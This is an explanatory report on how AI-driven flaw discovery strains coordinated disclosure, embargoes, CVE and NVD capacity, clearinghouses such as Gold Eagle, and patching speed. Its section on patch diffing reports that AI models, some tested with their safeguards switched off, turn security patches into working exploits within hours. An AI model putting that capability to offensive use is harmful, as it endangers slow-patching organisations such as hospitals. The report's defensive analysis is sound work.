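Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described the first problem in August 2026. Developers normally discuss a fix for a few days and release it a week or two later. This time, according to Willison (2026), a website was receiving probes for the same type of flaw about ten minutes after someone shared the patch for discussion. Automated scanners try common attacks on websites all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's own test is stronger evidence, because he found that his agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing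 roughly what it was about", well before the public patch (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

Moussouris describes a similar case that Lorenc reported. A researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming, and Lorenc's team found the flaws that night with an advanced AI model. Kaminsky could ask a small community of experts not to speculate, but now anyone with a capable agent who hears a rumour may find the flaw before the embargo ends.

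The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers, were among the first to describe the second problem. In a spring 2026 comment on the news site LWN, quoted by Willison, the developer Willy Tarreau said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day, and that most were correct. He also said that two people were now reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another kernel maintainer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, the kernel's founder, complained that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had already fixed the bug (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'*).

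To see how much this matters, suppose someone else has a fixed chance d of finding the flaw each day. The chance that it is still secret after t days is then (1 − d)ᵗ. The daily chances below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Daily chance that someone else finds it | Still secret after 7 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 2% | 87% | 55% | 16% |
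| 10% | 48% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

A 90-day embargo will probably hold if the chance of someone else finding the flaw is 0.1% a day, but it will usually fail if the chance is 2% a day. The daily chance probably isn't constant, because many people try a new AI model on the same software as soon as the model comes out. A flaw that isn't found in those first weeks might stay hidden until the next model is released.

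Publishing a flaw can still do harm, even though flaws are often rediscovered. Another finder may be friendly, but publication informs every attacker at once. Valsorda points out that attackers who use AI to look for flaws probably find it as hard as defenders do to tell real flaws from false ones. If so, a public report that an expert has confirmed saves attackers much of that work.

### Shorter embargoes or none

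Valsorda argues that the old exchange between people who find flaws and maintainers no longer makes sense. Maintainers and attackers can both run models that are about as good as almost any security researcher, so a finder adds little by spotting a flaw or keeping it secret. Sorting through a mailbox of reports is about as productive as sorting through a model's output. In his view, maintainers should therefore spend their time on checking, fast fixes and prevention, and treat an outsider's report like any other suggestion, which they are free to ignore.

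The replies that Valsorda added to his essay narrow his claim. Frederik Braun argued that some reports are still special, and Valsorda agreed that extremely severe flaws and highly trusted finders need their own process. Juho Forsén, who has reported many flaws in Go, wanted maintainers to rely more on trusted individuals, but Valsorda doubted that such relationships would be useful often enough to justify the effort of building them. Avery Pennarun expected the flood of reports to end once developers release fewer flaws. Valsorda replied that the situation would last at least as long as models keep improving.

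Anthropic has kept the embargo but shortened it. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old limits were based on the assumptions that people fix flaws at human speed and that different people rarely find the same flaw, neither of which is still true.

| Anthropic's time limits | Reports before January 1, 2027 | Reports from that date |
|---|---|---|
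| Publication of high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Appeal to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets the company extend a deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and by longer if the fix is exceptionally complex. The PHP flaws would have needed the longer extension, because the patch took 71 days. In May Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a lone maintainer fixing flaws one at a time could patch six in 90 days but only two in 30. Anthropic tries to ease the pressure by suggesting patches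 and agreeing on a pace before it sends a large batch of reports.

Anthropic's new limits also set no deadline for AI findings that no human has reviewed, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. This could become important because almost two-thirds of the reports up to November went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them.

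The Linux kernel's maintainers go further and treat any bug found with AI as already public. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes their rules. The finder posts a fix openly, without explaining how to exploit the bug, and privately sends the maintainers the *reproducer*, the code or steps that trigger it. Posting the fix openly gets it tested sooner, because automated tests and other developers can examine it. Keeping the rest private withholds the information that would save attackers the most work. If Madhavapeddy is right about hints, though, a capable agent could work out the flaw from the fix.

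In October curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public bug tracker, before any fix exists. This covers almost everything, since curl's most recent high-severity flaw dates from October 2023, according to a post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, quoted by Willison. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Josh Bressers (2026) supports the change because secrecy makes extra work for volunteers, who have to remember who knows what and can't use their normal tests or ask the community to review a fix. He admits that the benefits of public reports are still speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers.

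Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux, defends the older approach. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process driven by people and trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del "Vulnpocalypse"* (2026) makes the same case in more detail. Experts still have to confirm a finding, judge its real impact, write a reliable fix and advise the people who run the software, and they can only coordinate if they trust each other. This is a good argument for keeping experts involved but a weaker one for long embargoes, because trust among the people who know about a flaw does not stop a stranger from finding it.

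An incident in November supports a narrower version of Red Hat's position. The security company Semgrep had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw, and used the time to add protections to its product and prepare messages for its customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the patch was out. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026), Space Rogue, a Semgrep employee writing under a pseudonym, accused that company of chasing publicity. Space Rogue conceded that the disclosure process often goes wrong but argued that it depends on companies keeping their word. Some companies are trying to make the process more uniform. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Red Hat, launched Akrites in June to give critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according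 to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

### Defenders who patch slowly

Most of this dispute concerns finders and maintainers, but the choice of policy also affects organisations that install patches late. Suppose a hospital installs each patch 60 days after its release. Before then, attackers can see:

| Policy | What attackers can see before the hospital is protected |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's old limits | The patch for 60 days, and full technical details for the last 15 |
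| Anthropic's new limits | The patch for 60 days, and full technical details for the last 30 |
| Linux kernel | The fix for more than 60 days, because it is public before the release, but no reproducer |
| curl, for low and medium flaws | The report for more than 60 days, starting before a fix exists |
| A trust-based embargo that holds | The patch for 60 days, with details whenever the parties agree to publish |

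The hospital is exposed for at least 60 days under every policy. Withholding the details helped it more when attackers needed rare skill to work out a flaw from its patch. When capable agents can do this, whether attackers have the full details for 15 or 30 days matters less than the 60 days in which anyone can study the patch. A missed deadline is worse for the hospital, because the flaw is then published before there is a patch to install. Valsorda's approach would help the hospital mainly by preventing flaws, if developers use AI to remove them before releasing the software.

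Slow patchers benefit most from protection they don't have to install. A security company can add a detection rule to a product a hospital already uses, as Semgrep did, or a network that carries a website's traffic can block the attack before it arrives. A reader's summary on Schneier's blog lists this kind of blocking among Madhavapeddy's proposals. Both measures are most useful if they are ready when the flaw becomes public, so the companies providing them need some advance notice. A flaw shared with companies that protect thousands of slow patchers is much more likely to stay secret for a day or two than for 90 days, so a short embargo may be worth keeping even where a long one isn't.

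## Clearinghouses that check, merge and rank reports

A *clearinghouse* is a shared body that receives reports of flaws, checks them, merges duplicates, ranks them and passes them on. Suppose a bank, a security company and a student each use AI to find the same flaw in the hospitals' remote-access program. The bank reports a password leak, the company reports a memory error, and the student sends only the login request that triggers the flaw. Without a clearinghouse, the maintainer has to read all three reports to discover that one patch would deal with them. After the patch is released, each hospital's scanner, suppliers and government contacts may describe the flaw differently, so a busy hospital may not realise that it has already fixed it. To match these reports and descriptions, a clearinghouse needs an agreed name for each flaw.

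### Names, scores and a list of exploited flaws

The names come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which began in 1999 and gives each flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for the one in Log4j. CISA pays for the programme and the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs it. Several hundred *numbering authorities*, many of them software makers, assign numbers under shared rules. If a scanner's alarm and a maintainer's patch notes carry the same number, the hospital knows they refer to the same flaw.

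The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps the National Vulnerability Database, which lists every CVE entry. Its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to entries. A hospital's AI can compare those lists with the software the hospital runs.

Severity scores go from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 of the scoring system, the score for a flaw that affects only one program is the sum of two numbers, for ease of attack and for harm, rounded up to one decimal place. An attacker can use the hospitals' flaw over the internet, without an account, special conditions or a victim's help, so it gets the maximum of 3.9 for ease. It reveals secrets, which adds 3.6 for harm, but does not itself change data or stop the program. The total is 7.5, or "high". If it did all three, the harm would be 5.9 and the total 9.8, or "critical". The basic score does not depend on how many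 hospitals use the program or whether anyone is attacking it.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which began in 2021, supplies some of that missing information. It contains flaws that attackers have used, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by set dates. Other organisations can use the list to decide what to patch first. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has used it in an attack, so the list could not have protected the first hospital.

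### More flaws than NIST can describe

In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last minute. A lapse could have left new flaws without an agreed name, though it would not have erased existing records. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, notes that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure. In May 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, as EU law already required. It includes CVE numbers so that users can match entries across the two databases.

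The growing number of entries has been a more lasting problem. NIST (2026) reports that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but there were 48,171 new ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). A backlog had been building since early 2024.

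On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry. It now prioritizes flaws that are on CISA's exploited list, in software the federal government uses, or in "critical software", which includes programs with special privileges or control over networks. It still lists the rest, but as "lowest priority". NIST also set aside its backlog of entries from before March 2026 and stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already given one. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich an entry.

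The number of new CVE entries has since grown faster than expected. In April an engineer at Cisco forecast 70,135 for 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the total had passed 67,000 by mid-September, and O'Flaherty cites a forecast of 96,000 by the end of the year. If NIST matched its record year, it would enrich about 44% of those 96,000.

A missing score may matter less to AI defenders than a missing product name. Tom Alrich, who works on standard names for software, told Starks that a large and growing share of new CVE records lack a machine-readable product name. An AI agent can often work out the product from the written description. But if thousands of hospitals' agents each guess separately, some will miss a program their hospital runs, and every hospital will pay for work that NIST or the software's maker could have done once.

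### How Gold Eagle works

These public lists are of little use for a flaw that is still under embargo. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would stop participants from scanning the same code twice, find and confirm flaws, and help rank and distribute patches. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). Companies could choose whether to take part.

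The White House announced the Gold Eagle clearinghouse on July 14 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026) but did not say which agency would run its daily operations (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). By September, the law firm Wiley described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) as joint managers (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

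Gold Eagle adds to an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University built VINCE in 2020 so that finders, maintainers and coordinators could discuss a flaw privately. According to a presentation in the Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), analysts who support CISA check whether a reported flaw already has a CVE number or appears in an old case, and open a new case if it doesn't. They also put the finder in touch with the maintainer and ask the maintainer to confirm the claim. A laboratory can test the flaw's effects if necessary.

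That process needs an analyst at almost every stage. Gold Eagle is meant to automate the early ones for large batches of AI findings. The government has published few technical details, but the hospital case would go roughly like this:

| Stage | What happens to the three reports |
|---|---|
| Intake | The bank, the security company and the student submit their findings. |
| Validation | Software sends the badly formed login request to a test copy of the program and sees a password come back. |
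| Merging | Software recognises that all three reports concern the same fault and combines them into one case. |
| Ranking | The case moves up the queue because hospitals depend on the program. |
| Routing | A coordinator contacts the maintainer and later tells the hospitals about the patch. |

On September 17 CISA replaced VINCE with VINCE-NT for its own cases. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, reports that CISA now owns and manages the platform, and that it has better tools for ranking reports and handling cases that involve many suppliers. People reporting flaws to CISA should use VINCE-NT, and CISA planned to move active cases to it in the following weeks.

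Gold Eagle's results are unknown. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any count of reports, merged duplicates or patches. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should record a baseline, or nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

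### The private clearinghouses

Companies have set up at least three similar projects. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, the shared response team for critical open-source projects. IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell, and Chainguard runs Athena. Of these operators, Chainguard has explained most fully how its project works, in *Summer of Clearinghouses*.

When somebody publishes a flaw in open-source software, Chainguard's system fetches the corrected code, rebuilds the program, tests it and signs it so that customers can verify where it came from. The company reports that this takes about two days for most flaws, usually without human help. Athena applies the same process to flaws that are not yet public. Many of these come from companies that search their own applications with an AI model and find the flaw in an open-source component somebody else maintains.

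Chainguard argues that collecting findings is the easy part, and that a clearinghouse unable to produce and deliver fixes is "a mailbox nobody's checking". Chainguard sells fixes, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic's backlog of reported, unpatched flaws supports the point. Chainguard also concedes that a patch in its own catalogue protects only its customers, whereas one that the original maintainer accepts protects everybody. It has promised to publish the share of its patches that maintainers accept.

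These bodies have no common route for reports. Chainguard's Dan Lorenc told Cybersecurity Dive that he and other organisers hope to work with each other and with Gold Eagle, and that each flaw will need "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". If Athena and Akrites both learn of a flaw in the same component, they have to agree on who contacts the maintainer and when the embargo ends. With *n* clearinghouses there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such relationships, or 6 for four clearinghouses and 435 for thirty. Chainguard therefore expects a few large ones to survive. Even a single relationship can fail, as it did when Chainguard released the PHP fix early.

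It is also unclear how many reports would need merging. Chainguard finds that its participants' discoveries rarely overlap, although they cluster in the same few dozen components. But the Linux kernel's maintainers see duplicates daily, and Anthropic found many among its own reports. This difference could arise if duplicates are common in heavily searched code and rare elsewhere. In that case, merging would save the most time for the maintainers of the best-known projects.

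### Objections to Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who join. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. Lorenc doubted that anybody would think of the clearinghouse first, but expected people to use it when a flaw needs national coordination. It needs only the most serious reports for that purpose, but companies are probably most nervous about sharing those. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that reporting flaws could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 information-sharing Act may protect such a bank, but only while Congress keeps renewing it.

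Moussouris also said CERT/CC lacks the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Carnegie Mellon says AI will sort the reports before they reach an analyst. Suppose 100 reports arrive each day and analysts can handle 60. After a month, the queue holds 1,200 reports and a new one waits 20 days. If software removes 30 duplicates and 10 false reports a day, the queue stops growing.

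Lorenc thinks worries about false reports are out of date, because organisations have become much better at recognising them. Outside checks of Anthropic's findings support this view. But Claude's inflated severity ratings suggest that ranking may still need experts even after automated tests do the checking. Even perfect ranking would not give volunteer maintainers more time to write patches.

The Treasury's leading role drew criticism too. Moussouris argued that the Treasury has no experience of this work and no relationships with researchers and maintainers, who have trusted CERT/CC and CISA for years. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, pointed out that Congress had given the job to CISA and said the government should restaff that agency instead. One argument for the Treasury is that it already works with large banks, which were among the first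 companies to use Mythos. CISA's control of VINCE-NT answers part of the criticism, but makes it less obvious what the Treasury adds apart from access to banks.

Stamos saw no need for the government to step in, because private companies were already coordinating well. The Internet Governance Project calls the clearinghouse a way to expand state control over AI. It would rather have advanced models go directly to the organisations that run and maintain software, because they know their own systems and have strong reasons to protect them. It cites Project Glasswing as proof that this works.

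Glasswing supports this for companies that own their code, because a federal office would only have delayed their fixes. It is weaker evidence for open-source projects, where most of the reported flaws are still unpatched and self-interest gives companies too little reason to help. Lorenc and Moussouris see a useful role for government here. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting, so it can advise maintainers on what to fix first and tell power companies or hospitals which patches are urgent.

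Finally, a large store of unpatched flaws would be valuable to thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies when they could find everything in one place. Chainguard replies that a clearinghouse should be a flow and not a vault, with each flaw leaving as soon as a fix is ready. The average number of flaws in the store is

flaws held = flaws arriving per day × average days until each is fixed

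If 50 flaws arrive each day and take 71 days to fix, as the PHP flaws did, the store holds about 3,550, compared with 700 if they take 14 days. Faster fixing therefore protects the clearinghouse as well as its users. For Athena, Chainguard reports more than 20,000 findings received and just over 2,000 patches shipped. Some findings must be false or duplicates, and one patch can fix several, but many are probably still in the store.

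### When the government also attacks

The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones. An unpatched flaw is useful for both jobs. The executive order makes the agency an adviser to the clearinghouse, and the NSA's parent department helps manage Gold Eagle. A researcher who reports a flaw might reasonably wonder whether the NSA will use it before the maintainer can fix it. The agency has kept serious flaws secret before, including the Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited in 2017.

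The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the software flaws its own agencies find or keep them secret. The government published the current charter in 2017. An agency that discovers an unknown flaw submits it to a board of intelligence, military and civilian agencies, including the Treasury. Board members consider how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm an attack could do, and how useful the flaw would be for spying or law enforcement. They vote if they cannot agree. If they decide to keep the flaw secret, they review that decision every year. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the NSA provides the board's secretariat. In the 2023 fiscal year the government disclosed 39 flaws through this process, including ten that agencies had first submitted in earlier years, but it did not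 reveal how many it kept secret.

The charter exempts flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure, so a report to Gold Eagle should go to the maintainer without a vote on whether to keep the flaw secret. However, the exemption does not settle who may read the report or what they may do with it during the embargo. Flaws that Gold Eagle finds through its own scanning are government discoveries, so the board would presumably have to consider them.

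AI weakens the case for hoarding flaws. If somebody else has a 2% chance of finding a flaw each day, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that it stays secret for a year is less than 0.1%. An agency with capable models can also find many flaws without reading anybody's reports. But outsiders cannot see what an intelligence agency does, so they may withhold reports simply because they suspect it of hoarding. The government could reduce this suspicion by letting only the people who coordinate fixes open reports of unpatched flaws, logging who opens them, and having an independent inspector check the log.

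### One central body or a federation

Defenders could send all their reports to a single clearinghouse or create a federation, in which several clearinghouses keep their own reports and cooperate under shared rules.

| Test | One central body | A federation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Staff check and rank each flaw once, but a backlog delays everybody. | Members work in parallel, but duplicate some checks and must negotiate embargoes. |
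| Trust | Everybody has to trust the same operator. | Finders can choose a member they trust, but members must trust each other. |
| Loss if breached | A thief gets everything. | A thief gets one member's reports, and any that others have shared with it. |
| Reach across borders | Foreign governments and companies may refuse to take part. | Countries can keep their own reports and still cooperate. |

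A federation does not necessarily lose fewer flaws to thieves than a central store. Suppose a central store holds reports of 10,000 flaws and has a 10% chance of a breach each year. Its expected loss is 1,000 flaws a year. Ten stores with 1,000 flaws each and the same chance of a breach have the same expected loss in total. If their defences are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is breached in a given year, but almost no chance that all ten are. A federation is therefore much less likely to lose everything at once, but it has small breaches more often. It does worse than this if its smaller members have weaker security, which Chainguard expects, or if its members all hold copies of the same reports.

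Working across borders is the hardest task for a central clearinghouse. Chainguard predicts that no country will send unpatched flaws in its essential services through another country's clearinghouse. European law already directs reports of exploited flaws to European authorities, and Chinese law directs reports to a Chinese ministry. A German maintainer could cooperate with Gold Eagle on one case without agreeing to send it everything. The NSA's involvement makes it easier for defenders outside the United States to decide against sending everything.

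The CVE programme already combines the two designs. Many numbering authorities handle their own reports and assign their own numbers, but they publish to one list. The funding scare shows that even this arrangement can depend on a single contract. Clearinghouses could treat secret flaws similarly. Each would keep its full reports and tell the others only which component is affected, so that they can spot likely duplicates. Even this could be dangerous, because Madhavapeddy's agents needed only a rough description to find a flaw. The clearinghouses would therefore have to protect these hints almost as carefully as the full reports.

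## Getting fixes and defensive AI to every defender

A clearinghouse can help a maintainer release a patch sooner, but each of the four hundred hospitals still has to install it. Until a hospital does, the patch may put it in more danger, because attackers can study the patch too.

### How attackers learn from a patch

An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see which lines the maintainer changed, and work out what flaw the change was meant to fix. Security researchers call this *patch diffing*. If the patch for the hospitals' remote-access program adds a check on the format of login requests, the attacker knows to try badly formed ones. Researchers call a public flaw that some users have not yet patched an *N-day*.

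Patch diffing used to be slow work for specialists, which gave defenders time. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* cites a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, a security company, in which 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used remote-access equipment, took about two weeks to appear.

AI has removed most of that delay. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who gave a language model the changes in a security patch for React, a popular tool for building websites, and had a working exploit half an hour later. This used to take experienced specialists days. SecurityWeek reported that when Anthropic tested its own models in June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview produced 16 working exploits for Firefox and Windows within hours. Anthropic's public models, with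 their safeguards switched off, did less well but also produced some. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI system could turn a patch into an exploit without human help.

These were all tests by researchers. An attacker with an exploit still has to find hospitals that run the program and get something valuable out of them. But defenders can no longer count on the weeks that patch diffing used to take.

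### The exposure window

A hospital's *exposure window* is the time during which attackers can exploit a flaw and the hospital has not yet installed the patch:

exposure window = installation time − exploit time

Both times are in days after the patch's release. The exploit time, usually called *time-to-exploit*, is negative if attackers have an exploit before the release. If the hospital installs the patch before anyone has an exploit, it has no exposure window.

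The table compares three hospitals: one that takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's 2026 figures, one that meets the two-week target in the British survey, and one that takes two days.

| When attackers first use the flaw | Installed on day 43 | Installed on day 14 | Installed on day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 59, as in the WannaCry attack of 2017 | No exposure | No exposure | No exposure |
| Day 4, as with a BeyondTrust flaw in 2026 | 39 days | 10 days | No exposure |
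| Day 0, if AI writes an exploit within hours | 43 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| Day −7, Mandiant's average for 2025 | 50 days | 21 days | 9 days |

A hospital that takes 43 days to install a patch would have been safe from WannaCry with 16 days to spare. At the same speed, it is now exposed for more than a month. In the last row, even a hospital that installs patches instantly is exposed for a week, when it has to rely on detection, shared warnings and limits on what an intruder can reach.

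### What the 2026 measurements count

The figure of −7 days is an estimated mean from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) concludes from it that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists. The figure was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be −7 days even when most patches come out before attackers exploit the flaws. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is −7 days. The average also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits.

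Another project, the Zero Day Clock, reported a mean of −8 hours in July 2026, down from 21.5 days in 2025, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Its 2025 figure is four weeks later than Mandiant's. Part of the gap may arise because the Zero Day Clock counts from public disclosure and Mandiant counts from the patch. If a flaw becomes public on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the patch arrives on Friday, the Zero Day Clock's method gives +2 days and Mandiant's gives −2. The two probably also track different sets of flaws. Either series can show a trend, but their figures cannot be compared with each other.

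Google's threat analysts counted flaws month by month in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main results:

| Monthly figures | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) |
| Flaws exploited | 10.5 (average for 2025) | 18 (average for January to August 2026) |
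| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 |

After subtracting zero-days from the total, the number of exploited N-days almost tripled, from 2.5 a month in 2025 to 7 a month in 2026. N-days account for 60% of the growth in the total. Google suggested that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, which would fit the laboratory results, but it did not report observing this. The trend may also be changing, since the number of exploited zero-days jumped to 22 in August.

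In one example from the study, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

Attackers exploit eighteen flaws a month, about 0.2% of the number disclosed in August. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the flaws Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but these still make up only 3% of the total. A hospital that could predict which flaws attackers will choose would have very few to patch urgently.

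### How long defenders take

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, drawn from anonymised cases supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and investigators. Of the breaches that did not come from staff errors or misuse, 31% began with an exploited flaw and 13% with a stolen password. Flaws had never before ranked first in Verizon's reports. Mandiant's figure for exploits is almost the same, at 32%, but they have topped its list for six years in a row. Mandiant sees only the cases its clients hire it to investigate, which probably explains why exploits topped its list earlier.

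Verizon also measured how organisations patch the flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025 they fully fixed 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The figures cover more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. The median presumably leaves out flaws that organisations never fully fixed, so 43 days probably understates the typical delay.

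Qualys, the security company that contributed the patching records, reports a median patching time of only 9 days. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon's figure appears to run until an organisation has fixed every machine. If a hospital has 100 computers and patches 50 of them by day 9, another 49 by day 40 and the last on day 43, the first method gives a median of 9 days and the second gives 43 days. The longer figure is the better guide to the hospital's exposure because an intruder may need only one unpatched computer to get in.

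Organisations fell behind even though they closed more instances than ever before. The number of instances in Qualys's records grew from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, and 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier. Verizon's researchers, quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, suggest that patching may have a "speed of light", because even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of instances in the first week. Abbasi concludes that only automatic repair can close the gap. Qualys sells such products, but its records support the narrower point that several years of extra tools and deadlines have not made the human process much faster.

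Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI research into flaws, and disclosures have doubled since January.

### WannaCry and the patch that hospitals had not installed

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit the NSA had developed for it. Fifty-nine days after the patch, on May 12, the WannaCry worm used that exploit to spread around the world, encrypting files and demanding payment.

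The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals in England. Officials estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that every infected health organisation had computers that were unpatched or too old for ordinary support. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, for which a free patch was available. The health service's digital agency had told trusts to install the patch in March and again in April, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had.

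The earlier steps had worked. Microsoft knew about the flaw, a patch existed, and the warnings arrived weeks before the attack. But too few systems had the patch installed, and nobody with the power to correct this knew how many were still unpatched.

Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day. He registered a web address he had found in the worm's code, and the worm turned out to shut itself down whenever it could reach that address. This protected hospitals that had done nothing, but defenders can't count on attackers making such a mistake again.

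### Ways to raise coverage

The simplest way to raise coverage is to install updates automatically, as phones and web browsers do. The user no longer has to notice the patch, judge its importance or find time for it. This works well for ordinary office computers but less well for a server that runs a hospital's records, because the restart interrupts care and the patch may break other programs that depend on the server.

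A provider can also make the fix once for all its customers. BeyondTrust hosts its remote-access software for some customers, and it patched those servers a few days before it disclosed the flaw in February 2026. Customers who ran their own copies had to install the patch themselves unless they had turned on automatic updates, and they had only days before the attacks began. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that small businesses may be getting safer as they move to such services, because they share the defences of large companies. But their own connection to the service is still a weak point, and a provider with thousands of customers is a more attractive target.

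Some machines can't be patched promptly. A factory may shut down its production line for maintenance only twice a year, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner. These organisations can use *compensating controls*, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The hospital can put the scanner on a separate network, let it communicate only with the records server, and block the kind of request that triggers the flaw. NHS trusts could have used firewalls in this way against WannaCry. Someone has to check that the controls work and keep working, because a technician can undo them by connecting the scanner to the main network for an afternoon. Attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 38% of manufacturing breaches in Verizon's data, compared with 20% in health care, so such flaws matter more in manufacturing.

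Somebody has to keep writing patches for old software. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, but it released a free emergency patch the day after WannaCry began to spread. When regular support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, Microsoft offered businesses up to three more years of security updates, at a price per machine that doubles each year. The rising price encourages customers to upgrade, but a clinic whose equipment works only with the old version may go without the updates. AI should make it cheaper to adapt a patch for an old version, though somebody still has to test it on old equipment.

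### The danger of updating everyone at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection instructions to the Windows computers it protects. One instruction made CrowdStrike's program try to read a 21st item of data when it had only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many would not restart until somebody deleted a file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

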